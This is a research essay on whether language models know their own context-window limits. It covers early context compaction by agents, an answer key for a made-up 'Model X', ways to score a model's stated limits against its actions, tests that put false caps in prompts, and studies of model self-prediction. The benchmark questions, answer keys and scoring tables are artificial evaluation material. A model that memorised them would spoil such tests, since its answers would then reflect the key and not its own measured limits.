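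Avoiding long contexts may instead be sound, since Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that models become less reliable as their input grows. Anthropic tells developers that choosing what goes into the window matters as much as its size. A model that had learned this from its training text or from experience in training might clear out old material long before reaching its limit.

Kimi and DeepSeek lost about 8 points, which counts against the explanation that models compact early to protect their accuracy. If that was the aim, compacting didn't achieve it. The policy may be sound for Opus 5.5, whose accuracy didn't noticeably change, but that doesn't show that compacting helped. 20,000 tokens also seems early for reliability to be a concern, since older Opus models could already retrieve facts almost perfectly from much longer inputs. But retrieval is an easy test, and an agent's history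 of failed attempts and irrelevant documents could reduce reliability at shorter lengths.

The third possibility is that models learn to save tokens during training. According to Devoto and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers gave it a reward of −1 for any attempt that exceeded the problem's token budget. A model trained this way might save tokens even when nobody has asked it to. Shao and colleagues deliberately rewarded saving computation when they trained a small Qwen model to manage its context, giving a bonus for successful runs that needed less of it. The model's accuracy on a web-research test rose from 28.8 to 42.5 percent, and it used 12 percent less computation.

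This explanation fits Kimi best, but the connection is indirect. A penalty for long attempts discourages a model from producing too many tokens. Compacting shortens the text the model rereads, but writing the summary takes extra tokens, so the penalty doesn't obviously favor compacting early. Devoto and colleagues suggest this cause but didn't test it. They also don't know how the four models were trained, so the cause of the habit in DeepSeek and Opus remains a guess.

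The setup may also have contributed to early compaction. A model given a compaction tool and a constant readout of its usage could take them as a sign that the developer wants it to compact, and without the timing instruction it has no guidance on when to start. The instruction's large effect suggests that early compaction is an easily changed default, so its timing should not be read as a model's estimate of its own limit.

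An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the stated budget while keeping the task and the real cap the same, as Cognition did. For example, the indicator could show Kimi K3 a budget of 512,000 tokens instead of 128,000. If the model responds to the share of its budget it has used, its first compaction should move from about 37,000 tokens to about 148,000. If it responds to the length of its context, whether from caution or habit, it should still first compact at about 37,000.

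It is harder to tell whether a model compacts its context early out of caution or habit. The tester could use a task on which the model is as accurate with 128,000 tokens of context as with 20,000, and tell the model this. A model that compacts to protect its accuracy would then have no reason to compact early, while one with a habit of saving tokens would probably still do so.

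## Writing and scoring the answer key

Anyone who wants to test whether models know their own context limits will probably have to write the answer key from scratch. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 14,381 test items on models' awareness of themselves and their surroundings, but none of the 15 abilities it covers concerns context window size. Two parts of the benchmark are labeled as specific to the model. One checks whether a model knows that it is an AI, with questions such as whether it needs three meals a day, and the right answers are the same for almost any chatbot. The other asks about preferences, such as a favorite flower, which have no right answers. It asks each question ten times and gives higher scores for repeating the same answer.

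Research on training cutoffs is a better guide. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* gives several dates for each model. For Llama-3.3-70B, the developer's stated cutoff is December 2023. The model's accuracy on facts about the US economy falls to chance for facts dated after mid-2021, but its self-reports of knowledge continue for facts dated up to early 2023. The stated date and the measured date both belong in an answer key. The date when the self-reports stop is a test result, because it depends on the model's output about itself.

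### What each entry records

A key for context limits can separate its numbers in the same way. This is an entry for Model X, an invented model:

| Field | Entry for Model X (invented) | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot of October 1, 2026 | When the provider releases a new snapshot |
| Platform | Developer's own service, standard account, default settings | For every other platform, account type or setting |
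| Date of entry | December 1, 2026 | – |
| Advertised length | 1,000,000 tokens | On the day of the test |
| Enforced cap | 1,000,000 tokens for input and output together, with at most 64,000 of output | On the day of the test |
| Architectural maximum | Unknown | If the developer publishes it |
| Trained length | Unknown | If the developer publishes it |
| Effective length, lookup | Passed at 512,000 (97%), failed at 900,000 (78%) | With a new snapshot or new settings |
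| Effective length, multi-step tracing | Passed at 128,000 (94%), failed at 256,000 (61%) | With a new snapshot or new settings |
| Test conditions | Threshold of 85%, 500 questions at each length, evidence spread evenly over the input | With every new measurement |
| Predecessor's window | 200,000 tokens | – |

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the vast majority of providers version their models so that the weights don't change after release. Naming the snapshot therefore fixes what the model has learned, but not the cap. If a tester can't establish which model a service is running, it is better to have no entry. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* excluded one model for this reason.

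The platform field has to include the settings, because an entry that said only "Cursor" could be wrong by a factor of five. In spring 2026, the code editor gave Claude 4.6 models a window of 200,000 tokens by default and one million if the user turned on "MAX mode", according to *Claude models stuck at 200k context window size*, a thread on Cursor's forum.

Testers also need to measure the length of their documents with the model's own tokenizer and note the kind of text, because *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that how much text fits within a context limit depends on the tokenizer and the kind of text.

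The effective lengths need separate rows because a single one can reverse a comparison. *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization* (2025) lists estimates from earlier benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen-2.5, both with a supported window of 131,072 tokens:

| Model | RULER | Summarizing | Questions about long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 32,768 | 65,536 | 16,384 |
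| Qwen-2.5 72B | 131,072 | 32,768 | 32,768 |

The larger model can use four times as much text as the smaller one by the RULER figures, but only half as much as the smaller one by the summarizing figures.

### Questions that ask for one number

Suppose a tester asks Model X "What is your context length?" and it answers "128,000 tokens". That is correct as the effective length for tracing but far too low for the cap. It is also the context window of a 2023 GPT-4 preview, so the model may be repeating training data about an older product. The grader can't tell which of these interpretations is right, so a test question has to specify which number it is about.

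These wordings each ask for one entry in the key:

| Question | Correct answer for Model X | Action that depends on the same number |
|---|---|---|
| "What context window does your developer's documentation give for you?" | 1,000,000 | None |
| "How many tokens can this service process in one request, including your reply?" | 1,000,000 | Compacting a long job before it reaches the cap |
| "How many tokens can you write in one reply?" | 64,000 | Declining to write a 100,000-token translation in one reply and offering it in parts |
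| "What maximum number of positions does your configuration file give?" | Unknown | For an open-weight model, choosing the length when it launches a copy of itself |
| "How long were the longest sequences you were trained on?" | Unknown | None |
| "Up to what input length can you find a single stated fact at least 85 percent of the time?" | At least 512,000 but under 900,000 | Searching a document whole or in parts |
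| "Up to what input length can you follow a chain of linked facts at least 85 percent of the time?" | At least 128,000 but under 256,000 | Tracing through a document whole or in parts |

No action depends on the advertised length itself, because a job fails at the cap whatever the documentation says. The trained length matters to a job only because it affects quality. Questions about these two numbers can test a model's statements, but they can't be half of a paired test.

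The last two questions should include a short example of the task, because "a chain of linked facts" could mean two steps or twenty, and the effective length might differ between them.

### Setting up the matching action

The model needs to be able to choose between reading the document whole and reading it in parts, which it can't do if the document is already in the prompt. The tester can instead put the document in a file, state its length in tokens, and give the model tools for opening all or part of it. The length should be stated because models are poor at estimating it, and the test is meant to measure how the model responds to a length it has been given. The instructions should also say that cost and speed don't matter, since both are good reasons to split a document that the model could handle whole.

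The decision also has to be the model's own. In *Custom Models Set The Context Window to 1M*, another thread on Cursor's forum, users who connected their own models to the editor described chats that stalled. Cursor timed its automatic compaction for a window of one million tokens, but some of these models accepted only 200,000 to 272,000. The error was in the harness, though someone who saw only the stalled chat might conclude that the model had overestimated its window.

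A single split says little, because a model may break up documents out of habit, just as some models compact early for reasons unrelated to their capacity. Several jobs together are more informative:

| Job for Model X | Right action | If it acts on the cap alone | If it splits by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup in 300,000 tokens | Read whole | Reads whole | Splits |
| Tracing through 100,000 tokens | Read whole | Reads whole | Splits |
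| Tracing through 300,000 tokens | Split | Reads whole | Splits |
| Lookup in 1,200,000 tokens | Split | Splits | Splits |

The lookup and tracing jobs, both 300,000 tokens, can use the same document with different questions. If the model reads the document whole for the lookup but splits it for the tracing, neither the cap nor a habit can explain the difference.

Splitting the text is the right action only if it works, and in a tracing job it may not, because the model can lose track of its intermediate results between one part and the next. The tester should therefore run the job in advance both with the text whole and with it split. If Model X scores below 85 percent even when it splits the text, the right action is to decline the job or warn the user that the result is unreliable.

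### Scoring Model X

Suppose Model X says that the service can process one million tokens, and then splits the 300,000-token tracing job. A tester could score it against the cap alone or against the full key:

| | Cap alone | Full key |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: "one million" | Correct | Correct |
| Action: splits the tracing job | Wrong, because 300,000 tokens fit under the cap | Correct, because tracing already failed at 256,000 |
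| The pair | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The model's statements and behavior are the same in both columns, but if the answer key listed only the cap, the tester would report a conflict that doesn't exist.

"Consistent" means only that the answer and the action don't conflict. It doesn't show that Model X knows how far it can trace reliably, because nobody has asked it. Once the tester asks the tracing question as well, there are four main outcomes:

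| Stated tracing limit | Action at 300,000 tokens | Answer | Action | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | Splits | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| 128,000 | Reads whole | Correct | Wrong | No |
| 1,000,000 | Splits | Wrong | Correct | No |
| 1,000,000 | Reads whole | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |

A model in the bottom row acts consistently with the limit it states, but that limit is wrong. The tester should therefore score this agreement separately from the answer and the action. Scoring it doesn't require an answer key, since the tester only has to check whether a model with the stated limit would act that way.

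If Model X answers "200,000" when asked about the cap, it is wrong. The key shows that 200,000 was the predecessor's window, which suggests that Model X learned the number from text about the earlier model.

A useful test is whether the old window size also affects how the model handles long inputs. If it does, the model should split a lookup in 300,000 tokens into parts and process one in 150,000 tokens whole. If it processes both whole, the old window size appears in its answers but doesn't affect how it does lookups.

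A model can also earn credit by accident if it answers with the predecessor's window. A grader would accept "200,000" for the tracing question because it falls between the length where Model X passed and the length where it failed. The lookup question can expose the coincidence if the model repeats 200,000 there, where that answer is far too low.

### Tolerance bands and "it depends"

People and models round numbers, so the answer key needs a tolerance. Willison described OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models as "million token" models when they came out in 2025, although they accept 1,047,576 tokens of input. "One million" is 4.5 percent below that, so a 5 percent tolerance would accept it.

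The band must be narrower than the gap between the numbers the questions are meant to distinguish. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum input of 922,000. With a 5 percent band, "one million" counts as correct for the window and wrong for the input. With a 15 percent band, either exact figure would pass for either question, so the test could not detect when a model gives one in place of the other.

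For effective length, the band runs from the longest length at which the model passed to the next length tested, where it failed. The choice of threshold can still change the result, but a tester can easily check whether it does. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* measures how many quarters a model continues to claim knowledge after its actual knowledge ends. With a lower threshold, the figure for GPT-4o rose from one quarter to six, while Llama-3.3-70B's stayed at six or seven. A tester can rely on the Llama result but should mark GPT-4o's as dependent on the threshold. Model X's tracing result is also reliable, because any threshold from 62 to 94 percent puts its limit between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.

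Hedged answers need a rule too. The grading prompt in *STEMMA* separates direct claims about identity, such as "I am X", from indirect ones, such as "probably X" or "if I were from X". Answers about context length can have similar labels:

| Answer to the question about the cap | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "One million tokens." | Direct | Correct |
| "Probably about a million." | Hedged | Correct, with the hedge recorded |
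| "A million on my developer's own service, though other services may allow less." | Conditional | Correct, because the figure and the condition match the key |
| "It depends on the service." | No figure | No answer |

"It depends" is a good reply to "What is your context length?" if the model then gives the figures and explains what each one means. On its own, it can also be an honest reply to the question about the cap, because a model may have no information about the service it is running on, so it counts as no answer rather than a wrong one. But a model that always said "it depends" would never be marked wrong, so a report of its accuracy should include the share of questions it left unanswered.

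A model may also give different answers to the same question. AwarenessBench measures stability on its preference questions by squaring the share of each answer and adding the squares. If a model says "one million" six times out of ten and "200,000" four times, its stability is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If it says "200,000" every time, its stability is 1, even though every answer is wrong. Li and colleagues use this measure for questions with no right answer, but a tester asking about context length would also need to report accuracy.

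### Expiry dates

The cap is the entry most likely to go out of date. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* gave the total available window as 200,000 tokens. A tester who recorded that figure as the limit for all Claude models would now mark correct answers wrong for those with a million-token window. Two requests on the day of the test, one just below the recorded cap and one just above it, are enough to confirm the entry.

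Effective lengths last longer, because they stay valid until the snapshot, the settings or any harness changes. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* recommends remeasuring knowledge cutoffs when models are updated, and the same advice applies here. Old entries should stay in the key with their dates. If a model answered in October and the provider changed the cap in November, the answer should be scored against October's cap.

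### Separating knowledge from reading

A model that states its cap correctly may have read the number in its prompt. To rule this out, a tester can ask the same questions with no number in the prompt, with the true number, and with a false one.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, used these conditions to study how models treat their own names. They gave GPT-4o a list of good and bad words and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each one. A pairing counted as favoring GPT if it put GPT with a good word or Gemini with a bad one.

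| Condition | Pairings that favored GPT |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT website, where the prompt apparently names the model | 98% |
| Developer interface, no name in the prompt | 53% |
| Developer interface, told it is ChatGPT | 94% |
| Developer interface, told it is Gemini | 0.2% |

The preference disappeared when the prompt contained no name and reversed when it contained a false one, so it depended on the identity stated in the prompt rather than the model's actual identity. A tester using only the website could not have seen this.

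For Model X, the false number could be 400,000 tokens. These are the patterns to look for in its answers about the cap:

| Explanation | No number | True number | False number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the cap and ignores the prompt | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Learned the cap but trusts the prompt | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Only reads the prompt | Wrong or no figure | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
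| Repeats the predecessor's window | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

An answer of "400,000" in the last column is not evidence that the model doesn't know its context length. Some services set lower caps than developers do, so a model has good reason to believe a prompt that mentions one. Only the condition without a number tests what the model has learned. The condition with the false number tests how much the prompt can change the model's answers and, if the tester repeats the splitting jobs, its actions.

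A false cap could change what Model X says about its window without changing when it splits a document, and it wouldn't make the model any better or worse at tracing through 300,000 tokens. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* reports a similar result. Telling GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date cut the share of questions whose outcome it claimed to already know from 39 percent to 1 percent, but its accuracy hardly changed, falling from 76 to 75 percent.

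The false number has to be believable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that, in informal tests, models took on a false identity from the system prompt only if it was relatively plausible. Telling a model to "pretend" doesn't have the same effect, because the model drops the role when the user tells it to stop. It is therefore better to state plainly that the window is 400,000 tokens than to give an absurd figure or ask the model to imagine a smaller window.

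Any number in the prompt might also pull the answer toward it. Lehr and colleagues checked for a similar effect by telling models "You are not ChatGPT", which mentions the name but denies the identity. This didn't produce the preference that "You are ChatGPT" did. The equivalent here would be "Your context window is not 400,000 tokens". If Model X still answers "400,000", it is reacting to the number rather than the statement.

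For some models, testers can't keep a token budget out of the prompt. Anthropic's service adds one to every request to Claude Haiku 4.5, so a tester who uses that service can vary only the rest of the prompt. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a similar warning about training cutoffs, since system prompts and other software around a model can leak information to it that it didn't learn in training.

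### Asking a second model

Even with no number in its prompt, Model X may answer "one million" only because that is a common window size. A simple check is to ask another model, Model Y, for the size of Model X's window. If Model Y gives the same answer, Model X didn't need special knowledge of itself to produce it. Model Y should have a similar training cutoff, because a much newer model could have been trained on Model X's documentation.

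Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made this comparison stricter. They trained one model to predict its own behavior, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. They then trained another model on the same number and kind of examples of the first model's behavior, and tested both on new kinds of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for GPT-4o predicting Llama. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o, so the advantage in self-prediction can't be due to one model being better at prediction in general.

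Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had some access to facts about themselves that outsiders lacked, but the advantage was limited to simple cases. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after "Are you sure?" 74.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5 percent of the time. Models also did no better than a simple guess at predicting the length of their own replies, which a model would need to do to judge whether a job fits in its remaining context.

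Later studies disagree about how far such access goes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the idea the "privileged access hypothesis" and cites evidence on both sides:

- *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no clear evidence of it in models' judgments about language.
- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain themselves did so better than other models trained to explain them, even more capable ones.
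- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behavior were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models.
- Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's. Each model did no better on itself than the other did on it.

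The models in the last study were small, and Binder and colleagues had found almost no advantage in GPT-3.5, the weakest model they tested. The results may therefore disagree partly because the models differed in ability, though the tasks differed too. Even a clear advantage could be interpreted in more than one way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than other models, but doesn't take this as proof that they are aware of their own processing.

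The most relevant experiment for the cap concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Like the cap, temperature is set by the service and isn't part of the weights. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a sentence was written at a high or a low temperature. The models judged their own sentences no better than other models' sentences. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always said their temperature was high, whatever it actually was.

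Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider can look up a published context limit in seconds, so a model that states it correctly isn't introspecting by this standard. Binder and colleagues make a similar point about "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI", which a model probably gets from its fine-tuning or its prompt. Whether a model can state its published limit is still worth testing, but if a second model couldn't state the first model's limit, that would show only that the first had better information.

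The comparison is more useful for effective length, which a model can't look up unless someone has published it. A tester could show Models X and Y the same 50 results from Model X's long-context tests and ask both to predict 50 more, then repeat this with Model Y's results. The two models should have clearly different effective lengths, because otherwise each could predict the other's results well by predicting its own. If Model Y predicts Model X's failures as well as Model X does, the predictions give no evidence that Model X has information about itself beyond what anyone could learn from the 50 results.
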